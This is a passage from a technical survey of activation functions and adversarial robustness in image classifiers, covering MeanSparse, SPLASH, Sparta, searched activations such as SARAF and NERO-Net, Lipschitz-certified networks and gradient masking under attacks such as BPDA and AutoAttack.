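If μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, the blocked zone runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A perturbation that moves z from 0.60 to 0.69 has no effect, because the operator returns 0.5 in both cases. Moving z from 0.60 to 0.71 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.71, a change of 0.21, almost twice the 0.11 change without the operator.

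Clean accuracy falls as α grows, because the operator removes more of the signal. For values that follow a normal distribution, the loss starts very slowly:

| α | Values replaced by the mean (%) | Channel variance removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 68 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 95 | 73.9 |

At α = 0.2, MeanSparse flattens about one value in six but removes a five-hundredth of the variance. This explains how a small α can leave clean accuracy almost intact. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 75.13% clean accuracy with MeanSparse and 75.22% for the same network without it. At α = 2 the network would lose most of its signal, and with a large enough α every image would produce the same output. Real channels may not follow a normal distribution, so the table is only a guide to where clean accuracy starts to fall.

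MeanSparse's designers reported these accuracies under AutoAttack when they added it to leading RobustBench models:

| Dataset | Without MeanSparse (%) | With MeanSparse (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 2.11 |
| ImageNet | 59.56 | 62.12 | 2.56 |

A gain of 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to 157 of the 10,000 test images. The gain is smaller than many in earlier sections, but the starting network was much stronger, and the extra computation is slight. The size of the gain evidently depends on how one applies the operator. The designers had first reported only 59.64% on ImageNet, a gain of 0.08 points from the same starting accuracy.

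It's unclear which images the designers used to choose α. If they used the test images, the reported gains would be slightly too high. If changing α altered the outcome for 500 of the 10,000 test images, in either direction at random, the net effect would typically be about 22 images, or 0.2 points. Picking the best of several values could therefore add a few tenths of a point, but would not account for a gain of 2 points.

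### Does MeanSparse block perturbations or attacks?

Gradient masking is a more serious concern. The operator's slope is zero inside the blocked zone, so an attack receives no gradient from those values and can't detect which are close to a jump. The designers concede that MeanSparse masks gradients, and they ran several checks to see whether masking explained the gain.

One check was to add MeanSparse to a normally trained network, whose robust accuracy stayed near zero at a budget of 4/255. This rules out masking severe enough to protect a network by itself, and it distinguishes MeanSparse from k-winners-take-all, which raised a normally trained network's robust accuracy from 0% to 13%. But a normally trained network is so easy to fool that even a badly impaired attack should succeed. In an adversarially trained network, some images have only a few harmful perturbations within the budget,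 and a slightly impaired attack might miss them. A gain of 2 points could come entirely from such images.

Two further checks used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with GELU and α = 0.2.

| Attack | Without MeanSparse (%) | With MeanSparse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no gradients | 57.37 | 60.30 |
| The designers' adaptive attack | 51.56 | 53.56 |

Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain the 2.9-point gain under it. The operator also leaves most values unchanged, so it doesn't deprive the attack of information as a very low cap might. However, Square Attack is weak and missed many vulnerable images, leaving the original network with 57.37% accuracy, 5.8 points more than the adaptive attack did. MeanSparse may only have made vulnerable images harder for a random search to find.

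The gain fell to 2.0 points under the adaptive attack, which is a stricter test. But an adaptive attack can still be the wrong one, and this check did not test what happens when the attacker passes gradients through the blocked zone. An attacker can easily do this with BPDA, which keeps MeanSparse in the forward pass, so every score is correct, but treats its slope as 1 everywhere when computing the gradient. In the example with a blocked zone from 0.3 to 0.7, the real gradient at z = 0.60 is zero. BPDA instead gives the attacker a direction in which to push z, and after a few steps z may cross 0.7 and trigger the jump.

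The CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench includes a result from this kind of attack. Adding BPDA to both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD lowered the accuracy of the MeanSparse network from 44.78% to 42.25%. The lowest known accuracy of the same network without MeanSparse is 42.66%, so the 2.1-point gain from MeanSparse becomes a 0.4-point loss.

The operator was the same in both evaluations and only the attacker's gradient changed, so AutoAttack had overstated the MeanSparse network's robustness by at least 2.5 points, more than the reported gain on CIFAR-100. The retest doesn't show whether the gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are real, since the starting networks differ. But those gains are of similar size and depend on the same operator, so standard AutoAttack results are not enough to establish them.

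## The case for learned and automatically searched activations

Smoothing, capping, thresholding and sparsifying all began with a theory of why ReLU is fragile. Other researchers define a family of candidate functions and choose from it automatically, through training or a separate search. On this view, anyone who wants a robust network should select the function for robustness, because one selected for another quality will be robust only by chance.

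Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found Swish in 2017 with an automated search. A controller trained by reinforcement learning assembled formulas from simple operations, and its only reward was the accuracy that a small network reached with each formula on clean images. By luck, Swish with α = 1 later proved much more robust than ReLU in adversarial training on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 only versions with a sharper bend beat ReLU consistently. A search that measured robustness might have found those versions directly.

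### SPLASH: learning the slopes

Training can adjust an activation function along with the weights if the function has parameters of its own. Tavakoli, Agostinelli and Baldi (2020) designed SPLASH units, which are piecewise linear functions with several corners, or hinges:

f(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, z − bᵢ) + Σᵢ cᵢ max(0, −z − bᵢ), with b₁ = 0 and the other bᵢ positive.

The hinges lie at 0 and in symmetric pairs around it. Tavakoli and colleagues set these positions from the data, so training learns only the coefficients aᵢ and cᵢ. Every term is zero at z = 0, so the output there is always zero.

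With hinges at −1, 0 and 1, this family contains several hand-designed functions. Setting a₁ = 1 and the other coefficients to zero gives ReLU. Changing a₂ to −1 flattens the function above z = 1, which makes it a ReLU capped at 1. With a₂ = −2, the output rises to 1 and then falls. Adding a small negative c₁ to the ReLU setting gives Leaky ReLU.

Tavakoli and colleagues reported that SPLASH improved both accuracy and robustness. They tested it with FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two attacks that use no gradients: a one-pixel attack and the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original using only the network's predicted labels. The advantage over ReLU shrank under Carlini–Wagner, a stronger attack that optimises each perturbation over many steps with full access to the network. Misleading gradients can't explain a gain under the boundary attack,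 but because the gain shrank under a stronger attack, some of it was probably due to the weaker attacks failing to find perturbations that would have worked.

Learning the activation's shape also doesn't optimize it for robustness if the training loss measures only errors on clean images. Dai and colleagues came closer by combining learnable shapes with adversarial training, where the loss depends on perturbed images.

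### Sparta: an activation that depends on the whole image

ReLU treats a value of 0.5 in the same way wherever it occurs. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SPARTA*, argued that this uniformity lets perturbations through, and that a unit should take account of its surroundings. Their activation, Sparta, multiplies the ReLU output at each position p by a weight between 0 and 1:

Y_p = max(0, X_p) · φ(X)[p].

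A small network φ computes the weights from the layer's entire input X. One part of φ scores each position in the image, another adjusts these scores to the particular image, and a third scores each channel. Each weight is s(u), where s is the sigmoid function and u is the product of the position and channel scores. Swish has a similar form, z·s(z), but its weight depends only on the unit's own pre-activation z.

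Guo and colleagues replaced four of the ReLU layers in a ResNet-18 and trained the whole network adversarially on CIFAR-10. They attacked it using PGD with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is twice the usual budget. The attack had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates.

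| Activation | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 30 steps (%) | PGD, 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.34 | 68.46 | 31.07 | 24.36 |
| ELU | 82.92 | 68.56 | 32.43 | 27.02 |
| SiLU | 85.74 | 69.62 | 31.35 | 23.79 |
| Sparta, no image-specific part | 84.56 | 70.57 | 33.87 | 27.65 |
| Sparta | 84.52 | 70.69 | 34.19 | 27.45 |

Sparta led ReLU by 3.1 points after 50 steps, with slightly better clean accuracy. But ELU, which needs no extra network, came within half a point of Sparta. Sparta's image-specific part added little, and the version without it did slightly better after 50 steps. Sparta also raised the number of parameters from 11.17 to 11.99 million and made training 2.3 times slower.

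Accuracy was still falling between 30 and 50 steps, so even the longest attack had missed some harmful perturbations. Guo and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on retrained versions of the networks. Accuracy fell to 2.26% with ReLU and 2.62% with Sparta, a difference of 36 images out of 10,000. Both networks had almost no robustness left, so this test isn't enough to tell whether Sparta would help at a smaller budget. But it does show that a 3-point lead under PGD doesn't guarantee a similar lead under AutoAttack.

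One argument Guo and colleagues gave for Sparta is that weights below 1 shrink the gradient on its way back to the image, which makes the attacker's task harder. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking every entry equally would change nothing. But unequal weights can change the signs, which may send the attack in a worse direction even though harmful perturbations still exist. After ordinary training, ten-step PGD still fooled the Sparta network on 99.85% of the test images, so this effect can't have been strong in their networks.

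In another experiment, they froze the Sparta layers from a trained ResNet-34 inside a new ResNet-18. Accuracy after 50 steps was 24.97%, only 0.6 points above ReLU, so most of the benefit depended on training the activation and the weights together. They also tested max(0, z)·s(z), which is SiLU with its negative side set to zero. It beat plain SiLU by 1.1 points, even though the change creates a corner at zero. This agrees with the later result from Dai and colleagues that zero is the best output for negative inputs.

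### SARAF: searching over formulas

Learning coefficients can only produce shapes that the designer's formula allows. *SARAF* (Salimi, Loni and colleagues, 2023) instead searches over combinations of existing functions and scores them by the network's accuracy under attack. The search picks a function for each layer from seven candidates: ReLU, Leaky ReLU, sigmoid, SELU (a rescaled ELU), CELU, Mish and GELU. It can use a candidate unchanged, multiply it by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, or combine two candidates by addition, subtraction, multiplication or composition.

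Three numbers encode the choice for each layer. The first gives the operation and the other two give the functions. Salimi and colleagues give the example 0 1 4 7 | 0 2 5 2 | 0 6 0 0 for a network with four hidden layers, which decodes as follows.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0: use unchanged | 1: add | 4: compose | 7: multiply by 0.75 |
| First function | 0: ReLU | 2: sigmoid | 5: Mish | 2: sigmoid |
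| Second function | 0: ignored | 6: GELU | 0: ReLU | 0: ignored |
| Result | ReLU(z) | s(z) + GELU(z) | Mish(ReLU(z)) | 0.75·s(z) |

Each layer has 7 × (1 + 3 + 4 × 7) = 224 possible settings, so a network with seven hidden layers has 224⁷, or about 28 million billion. Salimi and colleagues give a much lower figure, 7 × 32⁷, which counts the choice of first function once instead of once per layer. Either number is far too large for an exhaustive search, and many settings are useless. For example, ReLU minus ReLU outputs zero for every input.

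The search uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes a small change to the current setting and decides whether to keep it. Each new setting has an energy,

energy = 1 − robust accuracy.

If the energy falls, the search keeps the change. If it rises by Δ, the search keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/(kT)), where k is a constant and the temperature T declines over time. Suppose a change lowers robust accuracy by two points, so Δ = 0.02. When kT = 0.05, the search keeps the change 67% of the time, which helps it leave a setting that is better only than its immediate neighbours. When kT has fallen to 0.005, it keeps the same change less than 2% of the time.

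Measuring the energy requires a trained network. To save computation, Salimi and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 candidate on CIFAR-10 for only 15 epochs, then trained the winning setting for longer. The search took about 6 days on one GPU. They used no adversarial training at any stage and presented this as an advantage.

Salimi and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary ReLU network under FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies FGSM in small repeated steps. Across ten perturbation sizes, the searched ResNet-18's largest gains were 16.92 points under BIM, 18.3 under FGSM and 15.57 under PGD. AlexNet, an older and simpler architecture, gained between 6.86 and 11.14 points on the same dataset.

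In a worked example from the same paper, with ε = 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 10/255), accuracy under attack rose from 6.48% with ReLU to 21.98% with the searched functions, still far below the 92.44% on clean images. The paper reports the same figures for all three attacks, but single-step and iterative attacks would hardly ever agree to two decimal places, so some of the figures are probably wrong.

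The 6.48% is suspicious because ordinarily trained networks usually have no robust accuracy even at 8/255. An attack that leaves 6.48% at 10/255 has probably missed harmful perturbations even with ReLU. Salimi and colleagues don't report how many steps their iterative attacks took. They also describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have selected the functions using the same images they later tested them on. They repeated the search three times with different random seeds, found a standard deviation of 6.7%, and considered the results reproducible. If that figure is in percentage points, it is more than a third of the largest gain.

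### The follow-up search

Salimi, Loni and Sirjani, in *Learning Activation Functions for Adversarial Attack Resilience in CNNs*, also from 2023, kept the same encoding and added a second stage. Simulated annealing finds a starting point, then late-acceptance hill-climbing refines it. Late-acceptance hill-climbing compares each new setting with one from several iterations earlier instead of the current one, so it can temporarily accept a slightly worse setting. They also trained each ResNet-18 candidate for 50 epochs instead of 15, and the search took 8.3 days.

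| Attack on ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | First search, largest gain (points) | Follow-up, largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 16.92 | 18.0 |
| FGSM | 18.3 | 23.8 |
| PGD | 15.57 | 17.3 |

The follow-up's abstract gives slightly lower gains of 17.1, 22.8 and 16.6 points. With either set of figures, the second search improved on the first by much more under FGSM than under the two repeated attacks. Salimi and colleagues used FGSM to produce the energy curve they published for the follow-up. If FGSM also guided the selection, most of the extra gain was against the attack used in the search. The longer training may also have contributed.

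Salimi and colleagues instead concluded that the gains arose because ReLU blocks useful information. They found that gradients were larger during training with the new functions than with ReLU, especially in the early layers. The larger gradients are some evidence that vanishing gradients did not cause the gains, but a large gradient can still point an attacker in the wrong direction.

### How a search can select against the attack

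A search can raise accuracy under an attack by making the network more robust or by making the attack miss more of the perturbations that cause misclassification. After ordinary training, such perturbations exist for nearly every image at these budgets, so candidate functions differ almost entirely in how often the attack fails to find one, and the search favours the functions that make it fail.

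Such functions are easy to build from the SARAF candidates. GELU minus ReLU, for example, simplifies to −|z|Φ(−|z|). It is zero at z = 0, dips to about −0.17 at z = ±0.75, and returns towards zero further out. Suppose a unit has z = 0.5 and the attacker wants to lower its output. The output is −0.154 and the slope is −0.13, so the attacker follows the gradient and raises z. For a single step of 1, the linear prediction is an output of about −0.29, but the actual output is −0.10, which is higher than before the step. A step of 0.25 would have reached the minimum. A search that scores functions using FGSM would give this one a better score because the attack failed.

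It's unclear whether the search chose anything like this, because Salimi and colleagues released their code but printed no formulas for the winning functions. The functions also brought gains under BIM and PGD, so their benefit wasn't limited to single-step attacks. But both attacks follow the same gradients as FGSM, so a function that misdirects one can misdirect all three.

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) describes a more recent search that provides a direct test. The search evolved entire CIFAR-10 classifiers, including the connections between layers, the number of filters and the choice of ReLU or SiLU in each block. It started from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search for accuracy, and each generation produced four mutated versions of the best network so far. The candidates had only ordinary training and were scored on a combination of clean accuracy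 and accuracy under FGSM at 8/255.

Valentim and colleagues deliberately chose a weak attack, FGSM. They explained that stronger attacks would have reduced nearly every candidate's score to zero, leaving evolution nothing to select on. This reason is practical, but it also implies that the candidates had almost no robustness to stronger attacks. They then trained the winner and NSGA-Net for longer, ten times each, and attacked both. The attack columns count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

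| Training | Network | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | NSGA-Net | 95.55 | 39.73 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Ordinary | NERO-Net | 93.47 | 47.88 | 0.13 | not reported |
| Adversarial | NSGA-Net | 84.89 | 64.93 | 50.75 | 47.13 |
| Adversarial | NERO-Net | 84.08 | 60.09 | 44.69 | 40.40 |

With ordinary training, the search improved accuracy by 8 points under FGSM but only 0.1 points under PGD. Valentim and colleagues acknowledged that calling the network robust would be misleading. After adversarial training, the evolved network was 6.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than the network the search started from, even though the search had scored it higher.

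The comparison isn't entirely fair to the evolved network, which has eight times as many parameters and may need a different training recipe. After adversarial training, it was also about 10 points more robust than NSGA-Net to perturbations of limited Euclidean length, although the search never used them. These differences can't be attributed to the activation functions, because the search changed many other things at once. The winning network used ReLU and SiLU about equally often in its convolutional layers, so this result doesn't clearly favor either function.

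### A sounder score

A better search would train every candidate adversarially. Valentim and colleagues avoided this because they wanted to isolate the architecture's own contribution. That is a reasonable aim, but someone choosing an activation for a robust network will train the network adversarially anyway, and needs to know which function works best with that training. Adversarial training would also address the concern about selection, because candidates would keep measurable accuracy under a strong attack.

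The attack would have to be strong enough to miss few harmful perturbations. Valentim and colleagues found that AutoAttack's two versions of PGD accounted for almost all of its effect on their adversarially trained networks, with the other two attacks adding less than 0.1 points. The two PGD attacks could therefore score candidates with less computation, counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both. A search over unusual functions would still need a gradient-free attack as a check, since it may find a function on which every version of PGD fails. *SA-FGSM* proposes using simulated annealing for the attack. This method first explores the permitted perturbations at random and then finishes with a gradient step, to avoid the local optima in which PGD can get stuck.

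The score also has to rule out networks that give nearly every image the same answer. Valentim and colleagues noticed that these networks can look very robust, because their answers rarely change and the attack is run only on images they classified correctly. They penalised any network that predicted one class more than 90% of the time. Measuring robust accuracy over all test images would also expose such networks. The final result should be measured on different images from those used for selection, as it was in the NERO-Net experiments.

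Adversarial training would make the search slower. Seven-step PGD adds about seven extra passes through the network to each training step, so a 6-day SARAF search would take roughly 48 days with the same number of candidates. With single-step adversarial training, it would take about 12 days. *Efficient Search for Customized Activation Functions with Gradient Descent* (2024) suggests a way to reduce this time, although robustness is not its aim. It adapts methods from architecture search that choose among operations by gradient descent and have cut search times in that field by orders of magnitude. An adversarial loss could in principle guide the same procedure, but the search would then rely on gradients through the functions it was choosing, so the finished network would still need to be tested with an independent attack.

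## Activations for networks with a proven bound on sensitivity

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and changing the attacker's gradient erased MeanSparse's gain on CIFAR-100. Some researchers therefore judge an activation function by the robustness they can prove for networks that use it. They measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so if the proof is sound, no later attack can reduce it.

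### From the margin to a certified radius

The usual proof relies on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change, with both measured as Euclidean lengths. A perturbation δ moves the vector of class scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2·L‖δ‖₂. If F_y is the highest score, the answer therefore can't change for any perturbation shorter than

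radius = (F_y(x) − the next highest score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the certified radius is 0.28. Computing it takes only one pass through the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

A small L is hard to obtain. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these constants over all layers bounds L, but in an ordinary network this bound is usually far too large to be useful. A large margin alone doesn't prove robustness, because the margin can fall to zero within a short distance. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 image, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

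Designers therefore keep every linear layer's norm at 1 or below and use activation functions that never increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU, capped ReLU and the tent function qualify. GELU has a maximum slope of 1.13, which would compound to a factor of about 11 over twenty layers, so it needs rescaling first. JumpReLU, k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse have jumps and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant, so this method can't certify networks that use them.

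### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

A network with L = 1 may change its output by at most one unit per unit of input change. To get large margins, its output should change at as close to this maximum rate as possible. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that if every layer also obeys this limit, a ReLU network can reach the maximum rate at almost every input only if it is linear.

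If the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, no layer can shorten it during backpropagation, because no other layer can lengthen it to compensate. A ReLU unit that is off sets its entry of the gradient to zero, so every unit that affects the output must be on almost everywhere, which makes the network linear. The proof covers any activation that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, including tanh and softplus.

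The absolute value |x| is the simplest example of the loss. Suppose the first layer has weights (1, −1)/√2, a vector of length 1. For x = 3, the two pre-activations are 2.12 and −2.12. ReLU keeps the first and zeroes the second, and output weights of (1, 1)/√2 then give 1.5. For x = −3, ReLU keeps the second instead, and the output is again 1.5. The network therefore computes |x|/2, and no other weights within the limit give a steeper symmetric function. Without the limit, two ReLU units could compute |x| exactly, using weights of 1 and −1.

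MaxMin instead sorts the pair, putting the larger value first. Both x = 3 and x = −3 then give (2.12, −2.12), which output weights of (1, −1)/√2 combine into 3. Half of that output comes from the negative value, which ReLU sets to zero. If a class margin depended on this function, MaxMin would give a certified radius twice as large as ReLU would.

Anil and colleagues found the same weakness in larger problems. They trained networks to fit cones with a slope of 1, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect fit. With 128 input dimensions and three layers, ReLU scored 0.51 and MaxMin 0.87. With seven layers, the scores rose to 0.60 and 0.95. When they trained ReLU classifiers on MNIST under a Lipschitz constraint, up to about 10% of the units stayed active for every image. These units contributed no nonlinearity, which is the compromise the theorem predicts.

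### Sorting, folding and zigzags

MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. GroupSort divides a layer's pre-activations into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so backpropagating through the activation doesn't change the gradient's norm. The main alternatives also preserve this norm.

| Activation | Effect on the pre-activations | What training can adjust |
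|---|---|---|
| GroupSort | sorts each group | nothing |
| MaxMin | sorts each pair | nothing |
| Householder | reflects a vector z if v·z ≤ 0, otherwise leaves it unchanged | the direction v |
| N-activation | rises, falls and rises again, always with a slope of 1 or −1 | the positions of the two corners |

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) introduced the Householder activation in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*. For a vector v of length 1, the activation leaves an input z unchanged when v·z ≥ 0 and otherwise reflects it across the plane v·z = 0, giving z − 2(v·z)v. MaxMin is the special case v = (1, −1)/√2, which swaps two values when the second is larger. They also proved that if a continuous, piecewise linear activation preserves gradient length, its neighboring linear pieces can differ only by such a reflection.

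They applied it to pairs of channels and learned the angle of each fold during training. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, cite a proof that Householder networks and MaxMin networks represent the same functions, so any benefit must come from easier training or from needing fewer layers or units.

It was unclear whether MaxMin itself was expressive enough. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with L = 1, but only when a different norm limits the weights. They left the Euclidean case open. Prach and Lampert then found a function of a single variable that MaxMin networks can't represent exactly under the Euclidean limit:

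- x + 1 for x ≤ −½
- −x for x between −½ and ½
- x − 1 for x ≥ ½.

The same proof rules out every activation made of two straight pieces, including ReLU and the absolute value. The proof depends on how the function behaves far from zero, so it doesn't exclude a close approximation over a limited range. Prach and Lampert tested this by training three-layer networks on points between −3 and 3, and the MaxMin network still failed to fit the curve.

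Their N-activation makes this zigzag the activation itself, with corners at two learned positions θ₁ ≤ θ₂:

- z − 2θ₁ for z ≤ θ₁
- −z for z between θ₁ and θ₂
- z − 2θ₂ for z ≥ θ₂.

The N-activation returns z unchanged if both corners are at zero, and |z| if θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ lies below every value of z that occurs. Prach and Lampert proved that networks with this activation can represent every continuous, piecewise linear function of one variable with L = 1 and finitely many pieces. They had hoped that this would improve certified accuracy, because networks with a proven bound on sensitivity are usually limited more by how well they fit their training data than by how well they generalise. In image classification, however, they describe the N-activation only as a competitive replacement for MaxMin. The theorem covers only functions of one variable, and image classifiers may rarely need the functions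 that MaxMin cannot represent.

ReLU can also avoid the problem if the layer adds its input back to its output. Brau and colleagues list a layer of this kind that, with a single unit and no bias, computes

x − 2w·max(0, w·x), where w has length 1.

This reflects x when w·x is positive and otherwise leaves x unchanged. It is the Householder fold with v = −w, and in one dimension with w = 1 it gives −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that residual networks with ReLU can approximate any function with L = 1 and a single output. The case against ReLU therefore applies to plain stacks of layers, and a designer can avoid the limitation by using residual layers without changing the activation.

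### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Singla and colleagues compared MaxMin and Householder activations in convolutional networks of different depths. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. Each budget is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Layers | MaxMin, 36/255 | Householder, 36/255 | MaxMin, 108/255 | Householder, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
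| 5 | 59.18 | 60.12 | 27.09 | 27.39 |
| 15 | 61.36 | 61.92 | 29.66 | 31.10 |
| 20 | 61.87 | 61.76 | 31.08 | 30.99 |
| 40 | 54.39 | 58.12 | 24.13 | 28.48 |

The Householder activation helped most at 40 layers, where networks with either activation did worse than shallower ones. Its advantage over MaxMin almost disappears if the designer can choose the depth. At the smaller budget, the best Householder network reached 61.92% and the best MaxMin network 61.87%. At the larger budget, the best results were 31.10% for Householder and 31.08% for MaxMin.

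Changing the training loss had a larger effect. Ordinary cross-entropy does little to widen the margin once the answer is safely correct, so Singla and colleagues added a term that rewards a larger certified radius. With Householder activations, this raised the best result at 108/255 from 31.10% to 36.04%.

More recent networks perform much better than these. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features and uses an optimiser that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, so they preserve a vector's length. Its activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. In the paper's comparison, these networks had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly every budget.

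| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated training images | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

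The activation accounts for very little of this progress. Hu and colleagues tried different activations in the 256-million-parameter network, trained without generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 72.7% with MaxMin, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with β = 1. MaxMin and β = 0.5 can represent the same functions, since a rotation of the channels turns one into the other, so the 0.2-point difference between them must come from training or chance. The best setting beat MaxMin by 0.5 points, which isn't much larger, and Hu and colleagues report no repeat runs.

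### How small the certified budgets are

LipNeXt's 81.7% isn't directly comparable with the 75% that the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count reached under AutoAttack, because the two figures measure robustness to different perturbations. A perturbation of Euclidean length 36/255, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by only 0.65 on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 8, as the standard AutoAttack budget allows, gives a perturbation more than 12 times as long. The 108/255 budget allows about a quarter of that length. The Euclidean budget isn't stricter in every way, though, because it allows a change of 36 to a single value, which the per-pixel budget forbids.

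Covering every perturbation at 8/255 with the margin formula would require a radius of 1.74, and therefore a margin of about 2.5 when L = 1. Certified accuracy had already fallen to 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. A low certified accuracy doesn't prove that a network is fragile, because the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial image.

The guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial images existed within that radius. More generally, any program that estimates a layer's largest singular value by repeated multiplication can overstate the certified radius, because the estimate approaches the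 true value from below and stopping early makes L too small.

### Drawing lines around an activation

Other certificates don't require constrained layers. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee depends on the noise and the vote, so it works with any activation, even one with jumps. But the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, according to Hu and colleagues.

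The activation's shape also matters in verifiers that analyse a trained network. CROWN, the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), first finds an interval that contains every pre-activation a unit can reach within the budget. It then bounds the activation above and below with straight lines over that interval. Replacing every activation with its lines bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the image. For a per-pixel budget, the ε‖v‖₁ formula in the first section gives the worst case of each function. The image is certified if the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case.

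If the interval lies on one side of zero, ReLU is a straight line over it and the enclosure is exact. If the interval runs from a negative value l to a positive value u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. CROWN chooses this slope separately for each unit, which gives tighter bounds than the earlier Fast-Lin method.

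A smooth function such as tanh or softplus is curved, so two lines never fit it exactly. The gap between the closest parallel lines above and below it is at most the peak curvature times the square of the interval's width, divided by 8. Softplus with α = 10 compares with ReLU as follows.

| Interval | Gap with ReLU | Gap with softplus, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | under 0.001 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
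| −1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Softplus is easier than ReLU to bound tightly when a unit's input interval crosses zero, much easier if the interval is narrow and slightly easier if it is wide. ReLU is easier when the interval stays on one side of zero. Gaps between the bounds and the activation function widen the intervals in the next layer, so in deep networks or with large perturbation budgets, many units end up with wide intervals, where smoothing ReLU's corner makes little difference.

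## Do the gains survive attacks built for the activation?

A proven bound holds against every attack, but most of the activation functions described so far have none, so their reported robustness is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave strong reasons to distrust such measurements. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that all claimed to withstand an attacker who knew the whole network. Seven relied on giving the attacker misleading gradients. When Athalye and colleagues worked around those gradients, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed in part.

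A failed search for adversarial images doesn't show that none exist. A defender has to rule out every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Designers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which they attacked thirteen newer defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, though most had already been tested this way. They added an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. They concluded that a designer who claims robustness has to support the claim with a strong attack on that particular design, not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

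One reply is that hiding adversarial examples is useful even if they still exist. Xiao and colleagues intended k-winners-take-all to do this, and Erichson and colleagues counted the attacker's extra computing time as a benefit of JumpReLU. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument, writing that a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right under the definition of robust accuracy used here, which places no limit on the attacker's computation.

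### How an activation can spoil the gradient

An activation function can mislead an attack through saturation, jumps or randomness.

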